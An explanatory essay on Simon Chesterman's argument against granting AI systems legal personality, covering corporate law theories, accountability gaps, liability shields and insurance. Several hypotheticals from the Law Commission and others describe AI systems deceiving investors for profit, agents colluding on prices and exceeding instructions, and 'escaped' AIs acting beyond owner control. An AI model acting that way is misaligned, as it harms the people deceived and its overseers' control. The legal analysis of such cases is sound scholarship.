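# Simon Chesterman on artificial intelligence and the limits of legal personality

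## Chesterman's article and the meaning of legal personality

Legal personality is the capacity to hold legal rights or duties. An adult who has it can own a house, sign a contract, sue and be sued. Human beings have legal personality, and so do companies, universities and states, and in a few countries a temple or a river. Legal scholars have discussed whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems should have it too since at least 1992, when Lawrence Solum published an early and influential article on the question. For most of that time the discussion was speculative.

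Simon Chesterman, then dean of the law faculty at the National University of Singapore, wrote about legal personality for AI after governments had begun to tentatively consider it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, Chesterman (2020) examined the arguments for recognising AI systems as legal persons and found them inadequate. The *International and Comparative Law Quarterly* published the article online in September 2020 and based its April 2021 annual lecture on it, according to the event notice from BIICL, the institute behind the journal (*ICLQ Annual Lecture 2021*, 2021).

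On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), asking the European Commission to study how the law should handle damage by autonomous robots. It listed six options, five of which concerned insurance, compensation funds and a register linking each robot to its fund. The sixth was that "in the long run" the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons", liable for the harm they do. The Parliament worried that when a robot takes its own decisions, existing rules may not identify anyone who has to pay. But the same resolution held that, for the present, responsibility must lie with a human, so the Parliament was asking the Commission to consider electronic personhood as a distant possibility, not proposing it. The Commission did not take it up. Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor (2021), in *A conceptual framework for legal personality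 and its application to AI*, point out that the European Union has no power to decide who counts as a person in national law.

That year the Saudi government announced "citizenship" for Sophia, a humanoid robot, and Tokyo gave "residency" to an online chatbot with the persona of a seven-year-old boy. Chesterman calls both gimmicks and describes Sophia as "essentially a chatbot with a face". In *Legal Personhood* (2023), the Finnish legal theorist Visa Kurki also dismisses Sophia's citizenship as a marketing stunt, unable to tell what legal effects, if any, it was supposed to have.

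Chesterman argues that most legal systems could create a new category of legal person for AI, but that the arguments for doing so are "insufficient to show that they should". He puts the burden of proof on those who want the new status and finds that they have not met it. He grants that the situation may change, and he does not claim that creating an AI person would always be a mistake. Chesterman (2021), in the book chapter *Personality*, summarizes his objection by saying that the idea is too simple, because it lumps very different technologies into one legal category, and too complex, because it assumes that AI systems will end up resembling humans.

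Chesterman's argument rests on four claims. The first is that a state could make AI systems legal persons if it wanted to. The second is that the law does not need to do this to hold someone responsible when an AI system does harm. The third is that doing so could shield the humans and companies behind the system from responsibility. The fourth is that no present AI system deserves legal personality for its own sake. Chesterman treats the first claim as the easy one, writing that it "does not seem in doubt", but how easy it is depends on what legal personality is.

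### Two kinds of person, and two kinds of reason

Most legal systems recognise natural persons and juridical persons. A natural person is a human being, whom the law recognises simply for being human. A juridical person is a non-human entity, such as a company, to which the law gives certain rights and duties.

The reasons for recognising them differ as well. Nobody has to show that a newborn baby will be useful before the law counts her as a person. Companies, on the other hand, have their status largely because it suits other people that they should: it encourages investment, say, or lets a business outlive its founders. Chesterman calls a reason inherent when it appeals to what the entity itself deserves, and instrumental when it appeals to the good that granting personality would do for others. (He leaves the two terms more or less undefined; this is how Kurki reads them.)

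The usual arguments for giving AI systems legal personality are instrumental: there should be someone to blame when things go wrong, or someone to reward when a machine writes a song or designs a food container. Chesterman objects that writers who argue this way repeatedly use examples of machines that look or talk like people, a habit that Neil Richards and William Smart named the android fallacy. Such examples make the practical argument more persuasive by suggesting that the machines deserve legal personality, which the writers have not argued.

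### Why companies are persons

The company is the standard model for giving AI legal personality, but lawyers have never agreed on why companies are legal persons.

On the aggregate theory, a company is shorthand for its members. A hundred investors could each limit their losses by negotiating separate contracts with every supplier and lender, but incorporation achieves the same result at a lower cost. Chesterman thinks this theory is the least applicable to AI. A company consists of human beings and acts through them. Human beings also make AI systems, but they are not members of those systems, so there is no group for the law to treat as a single person.

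The fiction and concession theories have separate origins but are equivalent for Chesterman's purposes, since both hold that a company is a person because the legal system chooses to treat it as one. The US Supreme Court took this view in 1819, when it described a corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". Legislatures make that choice for policy reasons, and neither theory limits it to groups of humans, so under either one a legislature could grant personality to an AI system.

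Realists, by contrast, hold that a company is an actual entity that exists before the law recognizes it, and that its acts may not belong to any of its members. Some even call it a moral person. Applied to AI, realism would mean that a system could merit personality regardless of what the legislature thought. Chesterman observes that the theory appeals more to theorists and sociologists than to judges and legislators, and that in practice recognition remains "in the gift of the State". He sides with the philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in 1926 that "person" signifies "what law makes it signify", and that courts manage well without agreeing on a theory.

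That is a fair description of how courts behave, but it does not show that the realists are wrong about what deserves recognition. Kurki warns against treating the theories as rival answers to a single question. One can believe that companies really exist as organised groups and still deny them constitutional rights. Whether a state *could* create AI persons, however, is best judged by practice, which favours the fiction theory.

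### Yes or no, and then how much

In Chesterman's account, the law either recognises something as a person or does not, but what that status includes falls on a spectrum. Companies can typically sue, make contracts, borrow, own property and commit crimes, but they usually have fewer rights than human beings. Even in the United States, which has arguably gone furthest in protecting them, companies have no right against self-incrimination. Children and prisoners also lack some of the rights that other human beings have.

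A legal person with rights and no duties is at one end of the spectrum. Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives nature rights, including respect for its existence and the regeneration of its life cycles, and imposes no obligations on it. This could be seen as a way around the rules on standing, which decide who may bring a case, because it lets people go to court for an ecosystem without showing a stake of their own. Personhood without duties does not help those who want AI systems to be legal persons so that victims can sue them.

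The reverse arrangement would give an AI person duties but no rights. Civil courts mostly order wrongdoers to pay damages, and a wrongdoer that cannot own anything cannot pay. A central fund could pay instead, but that would be compulsory insurance, and the AI's legal personality would be a formality. Chesterman concedes in a footnote that a court might still issue injunctions against a system without property, or let it work off its debts. In ordinary cases, though, a duty to compensate requires a right to own property. A proposal for "AI personality" is therefore indefinite unless it lists the rights and duties involved.

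### Temples, rivers and a company with no members

To support his claim that states could create AI persons, Chesterman mostly lists unusual entities that are already legal persons. Indian law recognises temples, Ecuador recognises ecosystems, and New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person by statute in 2017. He adds that if one state recognised AI systems, others would probably follow, and cites a 1991 English case in which the court accepted the legal personality of an Indian temple.

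The examples prove that a legal person need not be a human or a group of humans. They prove less about AI than they seem to, because temples and rivers don't do anything. In New Zealand, trustees act for the river. Kurki distinguishes passive legal persons, such as infants, whose rights others must administer, from active ones, such as adults, who make their own contracts and answer for their own wrongs. The European Parliament's electronic persons would have been active, so temples and rivers are not precedents for them.

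The closest thing to a precedent comes from Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, who thinks American law already allows software to have legal personality, by accident. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) starts from the fact that Bitcoin lets software do business without a bank or an owner backing the money. Such software still lacks a legal identity, and *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2017) explains how to supply one using a limited liability company (LLC), a very flexible American type of business.

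A founder sets up an LLC with herself as the only member. She writes an operating agreement, the private document that governs an LLC internally, which requires the company to follow the output of a particular piece of software. She can also transfer the rights in the software to the company. She then withdraws, leaving a legal person with no human members that can own property and make contracts, and the software determines what it does. The legal premise is that an enforceable agreement can give effect to the state of an algorithm, as it can to any other observable fact.

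An obvious obstacle is that the uniform act Bayern works from, a model statute for the states, dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern replies that only one state needs to allow memberless LLCs. Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts defer to the law of the state where a company was formed on matters of its internal organisation, so a memberless LLC that is valid in one state should be able to operate in the rest. If no state allowed memberless LLCs, the founder could set up two companies, both under the software's control, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. Each company would then have one member, so the rule about memberless companies would not apply.

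Chesterman calls this "a somewhat tortured interpretation" of the law but concedes that it hints at how legal personality might adapt. In his summary, the founder adds the AI system as a member before she resigns. But in the version Bayern (2021) describes in *In the Company of Robots*, the LLC has no members and the software controls it purely through the LLC's internal rules, so Bayern doesn't need to show that a program can be a member.

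"Tortured" is a weak rebuttal, and Bayern had already answered objections of this kind. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, rejected the prediction that courts would find some way to block the scheme, whether because it strays too far from legal experience or because judges fear a robot takeover. Bayern (2019), in a post for the University of Oxford's law blogs, raised the good question of whether a company with no members really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously, and so in effect never. Still, the disagreement is ultimately about what judges would do with statutes whose drafters probably had nothing like this in mind, and reading the statutes closely can settle only part of it.

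Even if the scheme works, the company has legal personality and the software only runs it. Bayern writes only that autonomous systems could "emulate" many of the private-law rights of persons. *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, Häusermann's response from the standpoint of Swiss law, describes the result as de facto personhood in certain US states. This may be enough for Chesterman's purposes, because if existing company law can be stretched this far, a legislature should be able to create AI persons if it chose to. But the scheme also weakens the case for doing so, since anyone who wants an AI system to have a legal identity could use a company. Novelli and colleagues warn that a separate company for every autonomous system could be costly and inefficient.

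### Can a legislature make anything a person?

Kurki objects to an earlier step in the argument. Dewey's remark suggests that whatever a competent authority declares to be a legal person is one, a position Kurki calls the "Anything-Goes View". His counterexample is a sip of coffee he took at 5.35pm on 26 June 2022. A parliament could pass a statute making that sip a legal person, but it is hard to say what the statute would mean. So there are some limits on what can be a legal person, and the question is where they lie.

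Kurki argues, roughly, that a legal person must be something that can have interests, for which things can go well or badly. An active legal person must also be capable of rational and intentional action. Sentient beings and organised groups qualify, and AI systems might. He does not dispute that parliaments may enact what they like within their constitutions, but he denies that an enactment settles how it is best described. A law that calls a river a person may be valid and still be about something other than the river's legal personality.

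This follows from his wider theory, on which legal personality is a bundle that includes protection of life and liberty, the capacity to own property, immunity from being owned, standing in court, the power to make contracts and liability for wrongs. A legal person has many of these, though not necessarily all, and one or two isolated rights are not enough. A Virginia statute, for instance, gives delivery robots on the pavement the "rights and responsibilities" of pedestrians. Some scholars take that literally. Kurki points out that the same statute gives rights to bicycles, and that if a driver crushed one of the robots, the compensation would presumably go to its owner.

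If Kurki is right, some of Chesterman's evidence is weakened, but his conclusion is less affected. The Whanganui River may not be a clear case of a non-human legal person unless one shares the Māori understanding of it, recorded in the statute, as a living and spiritual whole. The bundle theory also blurs the yes-or-no line that Chesterman draws around recognition, because an entity can hold only part of the bundle. However, an AI system that trades or negotiates is a more natural candidate for active legal personality than a river is, and Kurki allows for that possibility. The main question is whether such a system has interests. If it has none, a statute declaring it a person would still bind the courts, but lawyers would argue over whether the statute had created a person or just an unusual set of rules about somebody's assets.

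Novelli and colleagues treat legal personality as a link between two sets of rules. The first sets trigger conditions, such as being human or registering a company, and the second sets the consequences, such as being able to sue, owe debts and own property. The social and moral grounds for having this link are its background reasons. In these more exact terms, Chesterman's "could" means that a legislature is free to write a new trigger condition, and his "should" is the question of whether the background reasons support it.

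Novelli and colleagues also distinguish a thin status, legal subjectivity, from fuller kinds of personality. An entity has the thin status if at least one rule gives it a right or a duty, or the possibility of acquiring one. Italian courts have applied the idea to the unborn child, who is not a person under the civil code but whose injuries can still give rise to damages. An AI system might acquire the thin status first and fuller personality by degrees. Novelli and colleagues suggest that if the law one day capped the liability of a system's users at the resources they had committed to it, the move to full personality might be under way even if no one had announced it. Chesterman treats personality as something the state either recognises or does not, which leaves no obvious place for such a gradual change.

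Chesterman discusses what legal systems and states could do without saying which branch of government would do it. Novelli and colleagues think it should be the legislature, because AI systems differ too much from existing legal persons for judges to extend the status by analogy, and because the political stakes are too high. They also expect problems across borders, since each country has its own rules on who is a person, and even within one country the word may have different meanings in criminal law and company law. Given these differences, one English decision about an Indian temple is weak support for the idea that other states would simply follow the first to recognise an AI person.

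## Does the law need AI persons to assign responsibility?

The main practical argument for making AI systems legal persons is that existing law leaves accountability gaps, cases in which an AI system does harm and nobody is legally responsible. Chesterman replies that these gaps are "often overstated" and that users, owners and manufacturers should remain responsible for what their systems do. He makes this point in only one sentence of his 2020 article, with a footnote citing two of his other papers, one on the autonomy of AI systems and one on their opacity. In the paper on autonomy, he explains why he thinks existing law can deal with these cases.

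### Injuries

*Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (Chesterman, 2019) starts with the death of Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. An Uber test car hit her in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The car's software detected her but classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. It determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard, but Uber had disabled emergency braking to prevent erratic driving. The safety driver, whose job was to take over if necessary, had apparently been streaming a television singing contest.

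Several people and companies were to blame even though the car was driving itself, so the crash did not leave an accountability gap. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks. Chesterman's general point is that an "autonomous" system takes decisions without *further* human input. Some human decided to hand the task over, and courts can ask whether that was reasonable and what safeguards were in place.

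For civil claims, Chesterman thinks existing law will deal with most of the harm. A careless driver is liable in negligence, a manufacturer is liable for injuries from a defective product, and compulsory insurance usually provides money to pay the victim. As cars take over more of the driving, responsibility shifts from the driver to the manufacturer. The industry grades automation from level 0, where a human does everything, to level 5, where the car needs no human. Up to level 2, the driver owes other road users the ordinary duty of care. At levels 3 and 4, the driver's duty would be lighter. At level 5 there may be no driver to sue, so claims would go to the manufacturer, who would presumably recover the cost by charging more for cars. A 2018 British statute had already extended compulsory insurance to self-driving cars. Chesterman does not consider even hacking especially new, because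 it resembles a stranger cutting the brake cables.

Chesterman admits some difficulties. In the United States, someone who blames an injury on a product's design has to show that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the risk, which is hard for cutting-edge technology. He thinks courts can manage this, and concludes that "the fundamental legal concepts are sound".

This argument is persuasive for cars, but cars are an easy case because they have registered owners and compulsory insurance, and the harm they do is mostly physical and obvious. The paper explains much more briefly why it should also hold for software that gives advice or spends money.

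### When everyone was careful

*AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives a harder example. A company tests a household robot to every applicable standard before selling it. The robot hurts no one in an enormous number of tests, but later injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody can find out why. It might have mistaken the infant for rubbish, or determined that the house would stay cleaner if the infant could not make a mess.

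The manufacturer could argue that no one could have foreseen this. The Law Commission thinks that argument is weaker than it sounds, because negligence law does not require anyone to foresee exactly how an injury will happen. A robot that moves around a home might obviously hurt a baby somehow, even if the chance is tiny. A better defence is that the manufacturer took every reasonable precaution. If a court agreed, the family would get nothing in negligence.

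So there can be a gap, but making the robot a legal person would help only if the law made the robot pay where a careful human would not have to, and only if someone had given it money to pay with. A legislature willing to do that could just as well make the manufacturer pay regardless of fault. The example concerns only negligence, and product liability may already make the manufacturer pay. The Law Commission also points out that the law leaves plenty of harm uncompensated when no AI is involved, so one has to show that this particular gap is unacceptable, not just that it exists.

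Another of its examples is a system for medical diagnosis. One company develops a general model, another adapts it using data that a third has prepared, a fourth may write the surrounding software, and a healthcare provider uses the result on patients. A harmed patient may not know which of them owed her a duty of care. She may need expensive experts to prove why the system went wrong, and the companies may treat the evidence as a trade secret. These are serious problems, but making the system a legal person would add another defendant, and the patient would still have to prove what it did wrong.

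### Contracts between programs

Some writers want AI systems to have legal personality so that these systems can make contracts. Chesterman answers that software has made contracts for people and companies for years, and that courts can resolve the resulting mistakes without creating new legal persons. He cites the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also did about 98% of the market-making on it, constantly placing orders so that other people would have someone to trade with. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords without updating the program that placed these orders. The program lost access to outside prices, and the supply of orders on the exchange dwindled. Six days later the exchange's software calculated that two customers who were trading with borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically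 bought ether for them at the best price available. Hardly anyone was selling, and the best offer came from the trading software of another company, B2C2. When there were too few orders to calculate a price from, that software used a fallback price of 10 bitcoins per ether, roughly 250 times the market price of about 0.04. B2C2 received more than 3,000 bitcoins for about 309 ether.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. The court readily found that the contracts existed, although no human on either side had known they were being made. It drew partly on an English case about a car park ticket machine, in which the owner makes an offer by setting up the machine and the customer accepts by putting money in.

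The harder question was whether a mistake undid the contracts. In common law, one party's mistake about the terms can make a contract void if the other party knew about it. B2C2's software did not know anything, so the court considered what its programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew between writing the program and the trades. It asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he had set out to profit from that. The majority held that he had not. He had mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms. Jonathan Mance dissented, arguing that a court should also be able to consider whether a party could fairly insist on keeping a windfall after discovering the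 mistake.

Both approaches depend on what people knew and did. Making the software a legal person would not have answered the question, because the court would still have had to decide what the software knew. Courts usually decide what a company knew by looking at what the people running it knew, and an AI person might have no one running it.

Chesterman's article does not discuss a limitation of the case. The court stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, so the same input would always produce the same output, and that it could only do what Boonen had programmed it to do. The trial judge had said that the law might need to develop if a computer could one day be said to have "a mind of its own". A programmer's intentions explain much less about a modern AI agent, whose bargaining behaviour comes from training. The court said that the knowledge of the person running a program also matters,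 and this would probably be the better starting point for agents.

### Crime and punishment

In a 2019 paper, Chesterman accepts that criminal law fits autonomous machines less well than civil law does, because it is about blame and most traffic offences assume a driver. American states have tried various substitutes for the driver. In Texas the operator is the owner of the driving system, and in Georgia it is whoever causes the car to move. In 2017 Tennessee went further and expanded the word "person" in its motor vehicle laws to include an automated driving system while it is switched on. Two years later, Chesterman found no sign that anyone had used this definition to impose liability or punishment.

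Chesterman sees no great obstacle to prosecuting an AI system that had the same legal personality as a company. A court could fine it, take away its licence or, in an extreme case, order its destruction. He asks what this would achieve and goes through the four usual aims of punishment.

Convicting an AI system would add most as retribution, because recalling a product involves no declaration that a wrong was done. Chesterman allows that fining an electronic person might be better than letting a crime go unpunished. But the money would come from whoever had funded the system, and many victims would probably rather see those people in court.

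A conviction adds little to incapacitation (preventing further offences), because the state can already recall a product or revoke a licence. It puts down dangerous dogs and takes faulty vehicles off the road without convicting them.

Deterrence works on offenders who weigh the penalty against the gain. When a court fines a company, it is trying to influence the managers. A fine would change an AI system's behaviour only if the system were programmed to pursue money with no regard for the criminal law itself. A developer who could make a system respond to fines could presumably also train it to avoid the offence.

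Rehabilitation looks more promising, since engineers can correct a system more directly than a prison can reform a person. Gabriel Hallevy, who wrote a book on AI and criminal liability, compares rehabilitation to machine learning. But engineers can retrain a system without a trial, and Chesterman adds that the state's coercive powers should not be necessary either. That seems too optimistic, because a company may not want to change a system that makes money, and the state would then need to coerce the company. Australia's National Transport Commission has suggested similar measures for automated vehicles, with improvement notices and enforceable promises to make them safer.

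None of this helps when a crime requires a guilty mind and no human had one. The Law Commission imagines a company that lets an AI system handle all its communications with investors. The system learns that false statements bring in more money and starts making them, and nobody at the company checks the messages. Under English law it is a crime to make such statements knowingly or recklessly. The company did not know about them, and it may not have been reckless if the risk had seemed remote, so possibly no one committed a crime even though the investors were deceived.

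This is a better example of a gap than the household robot, and it could support an argument for prosecuting the system. But a conviction would do little to the system that retraining would not, and it might let the company off lightly. A legislature could instead make it an offence for a company to deploy such a system without proper checks. *Operational Agency*, a paper from February 2026, proposes a third approach, tracing culpability through the AI system to the humans behind it without making the system a person.

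### Which thing would be the person?

Chesterman's complaint that AI personality is too simple is partly practical. AI systems range from basic automation to highly autonomous agents, with no clear point at which personality should begin, and a single system may be spread across many machines.

The Law Commission's diagnosis example shows how hard it could be to decide what the legal person is. It might be the general model, the adapted version, or the finished product with its surrounding software. Treating the general model as the person would make it answerable for thousands of unrelated products, while if each running copy were a person, a defendant could disappear when someone closed a window. Tom Whittaker reports in *Should AI be given legal personality?* that the Commission itself thinks it would be difficult to decide which systems qualify. Legal Futures reports in *Law Commission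 raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* that the Commission also expects AI persons would need some means of identification, just as humans have names, birth dates and national insurance numbers.

This objection is weaker than Chesterman's others, because companies have no natural boundaries either. A company comes into existence when someone registers it, and the law could similarly define an AI person as whatever someone has entered in a register of AI systems. However, whoever registered the AI person could draw its boundary so as to leave the valuable assets outside.

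### The case that the gap is real

In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), Karsten Brensing, an independent researcher who runs the AGI Rights Project, opposes Chesterman's position on accountability gaps. He accepts that developers, operators and owners can be held responsible as long as they have real control, even if it is indirect. But he argues that once a system pursues goals and adapts its strategy by itself, their responsibility becomes a formality, because they no longer make the decisions. He therefore thinks that requiring every system to have an identifiable human behind it is not enough if no human was meaningfully involved.

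His paper mentions Chesterman only in passing. It reports that the legal scholar Noam Kolt, drawing on Chesterman's later work, accepts that agency law (the rules for people who act on behalf of others) stops being useful where the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI cause the most trouble. This is in slight tension with the view that the gaps are overstated, but it concerns only agency law, and Chesterman relies mostly on other bodies of law.

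Brensing's best examples, taken from Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, are an "escaped" AI that acts beyond its owner's control and an "orphan" AI whose owner has disappeared. Suing the owner of an orphan AI is useless, however good the law of negligence is. But if the AI held its own money, making it a legal person would give the victim a defendant that could pay.

His other examples are less convincing. He says nobody can be held fully accountable in traditional terms when a self-driving car crashes, but compulsory insurance can still compensate the victim. He also cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when interactions between trading algorithms caused a market collapse that nobody had intended. Making each algorithm a legal person would not show which of them was to blame.

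Brensing proposes that an AI system should act through a limited-purpose operating company inside a holding company that humans control. The humans would bear ultimate liability and could undo the arrangement. He presents this as a form of legal personality that does not require deciding whether the system is conscious. A pilot using limited companies in the EU is under development.

The scheme is more modest than it first appears, because its legal persons are ordinary companies and responsibility ends with humans. Chesterman had already written that existing legal forms could provide recognition if practical reasons called for it in particular cases. The scheme helps with orphans only if someone sets up the companies before the owner disappears, and at that point the law could simply require the owner to buy insurance.

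The Law Commission is more open to AI personality than Chesterman, though it makes no proposals. It calls the idea "potentially radical" and says current systems may not be advanced enough to warrant it, but thinks the pace of development may justify discussing it now. Legal Futures reports that one of the Commission's reasons in favour is that personality could fill gaps in liability.

### How legislatures have responded

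Since 2020, lawmakers have mostly extended existing categories, as Chesterman recommended. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. The law firm Freshfields explains that it covers software sold on its own, and that in certain cases courts will presume that a product was defective or caused the harm unless the defendant proves otherwise. This should help people like the patient in the diagnosis example, whose main problem was evidence. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss, but not purely financial loss. In New Jersey, a 2026 bill would also treat chatbots as products.

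The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for how a self-driving car behaves. The person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The idea goes back to proposals by law reform bodies in Australia and Britain, which Chesterman describes inconsistently. In a 2019 paper, he correctly says that the entity would be an existing legal person responsible for the vehicle. His 2020 article instead cites the proposals as suggestions for giving AI systems a form of legal personality, so the Act supports his position better than that article suggests.

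These laws are strongest on physical injury. They would do little for the deceived investors, who lost only money, or for the customers in another of the Law Commission's examples, who overpay because two companies' AI agents have agreed to fix prices without either company knowing.

Agents that go beyond their instructions are the biggest remaining problem. Two Swiss artists created an early and fairly harmless example, Random Darknet Shopper, a program that spent up to $100 a week in bitcoin on random purchases from hidden online markets. After it bought a bag of ecstasy pills, the police seized the whole exhibition. The prosecutor disposed of the drugs but brought no charges, deciding that the incident was "within the realm of art". A company whose agent bought illegal drugs while ordering office supplies could not count on the same leniency.

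The contract rules are also uncertain. The Singapore Court of Appeal held traders to what their programs did, at least while the programs stayed within their programmed parameters. Those parameters are hard to identify when someone tells an agent to "plan a holiday" and it signs a year's lease on a villa. A stranger harmed by an agent would usually have to show that whoever deployed it had been careless. The Law Commission remarks that with AI, "unexpected outcomes are expected", which suggests that surprise should not be much of an excuse. But a company that had tested and supervised its agent properly might still escape liability. If that seems unfair to the victim, a legislature could make companies pay for any harm their agents cause and require them to carry insurance, as many countries already do for cars.

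## Would AI persons shield the people behind them?

Even if an accountability gap exists and an AI person would fill it, Chesterman would still be wary, because he thinks the AI person would also become a liability shield, taking over responsibility that humans and companies bear now. He argues that if the AI person is liable for the harm it does, the people who would otherwise have paid no longer have to, which gives them a reason to move their risky activities to AI persons. Victims then end up suing a defendant that owns very little.

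Chesterman draws on Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, who responded in 2017 to the European Parliament's resolution. They agree that a state could create electronic persons, but they think a legal system should mainly serve the people it already recognises. They mainly worry that humans would use robots to escape the consequences of their own conduct, and would build robots specifically for work with a high legal risk. They also worry about robots that nobody directs once they are running. Lawmakers could make the creator put money in a robot's account, but if the money ran out, a court would have nothing left to threaten the robot with, whereas a bankrupt human can still apologise or go to jail.

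Bryson and her co-authors' best example is the International Tin Council, an organisation of states that tried to control the world tin market. It borrowed heavily and could not pay its debts when the price of tin collapsed. Its creditors sued the member states in the English courts. The House of Lords held that the Council alone owed the debts, and the creditors could cite no precedent for making the states behind such an unusual entity pay. Bryson and her co-authors expect a robot person to cause the same trouble. It might even be worse for someone like a pedestrian hit by a car, who, unlike the Council's creditors, never chose to deal with the entity that harmed her.

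### Made up of humans, or made by them

Companies shield people too, and Chesterman admits that this is often why people form them. Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose only what they invested. The usual justification is that people would otherwise invest less and start fewer businesses. In return, the law requires a warning such as "Ltd" or "LLC" in the company's name, and courts can sometimes hold the owners liable if they abuse the arrangement.

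Chesterman would not simply extend this bargain to AI, again because a company consists of humans, while an AI system is only created by them. He does not explain why this matters for liability, but the reason may be that a company's directors are people whom the law can threaten. In most countries, directors can delegate work to a machine but keep ultimate responsibility for the company. In 2014 a Hong Kong venture capital firm announced that it had appointed a computer program called Vital to its board. The program was not a director under Hong Kong law, and the managing partner later conceded that the firm treated it only as an observer.

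Companies and AI persons differ less than this contrast suggests. A company with one owner, no employees and a single taxi is barely "made up of" humans, yet it protects its owner as well as a large company would. A legislature could also require every AI person to have a human director. Victims need some human or solvent company to be liable for the harm, and the law can ensure that, or fail to, for either kind of entity.

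### A replacement or an addition?

Chesterman's argument also relies on an unstated premise that making an AI a legal person would release others from liability, which personhood does not do in itself. If a delivery driver carelessly injures someone while working, the victim can usually sue the employer as well as the driver, even though the driver is a legal person. The law could treat AI persons the same way. Victims would then have an extra defendant, and the AI's makers and users would gain nothing by moving risk to it.

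Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, take roughly this approach. They treat personality as a flexible bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can take apart to solve particular governance problems, such as having nothing to sanction when an AI system breaks an agreement. On this view, a legislature could give an AI system the duty to pay without giving its owner limited liability.

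Whether AI personality would shield the people behind it therefore depends on how a legislature designs it. Still, Chesterman had reason to expect a design that would. The European Parliament's resolution did not say who else would remain responsible alongside an electronic person, and another option on its list offered limited liability to makers and owners who paid into a compensation fund. A statute that didn't say who else was liable could also help defendants, because courts often treat the free act of another person as breaking the link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. A manufacturer could argue that the AI person's decision broke that link. A legislature that wanted an additional defendant would have to state clearly that the existing ones stay liable.

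### A repair that nobody makes

In an invented example, the AI person's liability replaces the owner's. A self-driving taxi has a 2% chance of causing a crash this year, and the crash would cost its victims $2 million. A $10,000 repair would cut the chance to 1%.

If the owner has to pay for the whole crash, the $10,000 repair saves her an expected $20,000 (1% of $2 million), so she makes it. If the taxi is instead a separate legal person with $50,000 of its own, the owner can lose only that $50,000. The repair then saves her an expected $500, so she doesn't make it. She gains from the repair only if she has more than $1 million at stake.

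A crash is twice as likely as it should be, and if one happens, the victims recover 2.5% of their losses. This can happen even if the owner means no harm, which matters for the remedies.

### Piercing the veil, insuring the car, funding the slave

A court pierces the corporate veil when it holds a company's owners liable because they have abused its separate legal personality. Chesterman accepts that courts could develop something similar for AI persons. But he borrows a point from Jacob Turner, who wrote *Robot Rules*, that if a human can manipulate an AI system to avoid liability, perhaps the system did not deserve separate personality. The remedy is therefore most suitable where the system should not have been a legal person.

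Piercing the veil would do little about the taxi. The owner saw what a repair would cost and declined to pay for it, but she did not manipulate the software or hide any money. Some courts might count the taxi's small funds against her, but judges pierce the veil rarely and unpredictably, and Bryson and her co-authors quote a well-known comparison of the practice to lightning. They add that the remedy depends on a human controlling the entity, and an AI person might not have one.

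Compulsory insurance is more promising, and it doesn't require the taxi to be a person. An insurer covering the whole $2 million would have to charge at least $40,000 a year for the unrepaired taxi and $20,000 for the repaired one. If it passes on the difference, the owner makes the repair. The insurer pays the victims whether or not she makes it. However, the insurer must be able to tell a safe taxi from an unsafe one, which may be difficult with new software. If it charges everyone the same premium, the owner saves nothing on insurance by making the repair. The policy also has to cover the full harm, because a limit of $500,000 would give her too little reason to spend $10,000 on the repair.

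A legislature could instead require each AI person to hold a minimum amount of capital. The taxi would need more than $1 million to make the repair worthwhile and $2 million to compensate the victims fully, but few people would tie up that much money in a car.

In ancient Rome, a slave was property rather than a legal person, but his master could let him trade with a fund called the peculium. If one of the slave's deals went wrong, the other party could generally recover from the master only up to the value of the fund. Andrew Katz and Ugo Pagallo have suggested this as a model for AI, and Pagallo describes it as a sort of "proto-limited liability company". Chesterman replies that long-discarded slave law may not be the strongest basis for a proposal, but he is objecting to the idea's origin, which doesn't address how it would work.

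A more practical problem is that the peculium was for trade. A Roman merchant could ask how large the fund was before he sold the slave anything. When a slave injured someone or damaged property, different rules applied, and the master had to pay or hand the slave over. A digital peculium may therefore suit an AI agent that buys office supplies, because suppliers can check its balance or ask for payment in advance. It is a bad model for a self-driving taxi, because the people it might injure can do neither.

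### Cheap copies and shared models

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank gives the most thorough account of why capital requirements might fail. In his abstract, published in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), he treats AI personality as a grant of limited liability and considers when people still have enough reason to be careful under it.

AI persons would cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could divide a business among many of them. Suppose that one company runs all 100 of the invented taxis and holds $50,000 for each, or $5 million in all, which is enough to pay for two crashes in full. Repairing the whole fleet costs $1 million and saves the company about $1.4 million in expected losses, so it makes the repairs. If the owner splits the fleet among 100 companies with the same total capital, repairing the whole fleet saves them only $50,000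 in total, so none of them makes the repairs. Even with ten taxis in each company, each would have to spend $100,000 on repairs to save about $44,000. Zucca also concludes, in general terms, that entities of a few units preserve most of the shield.

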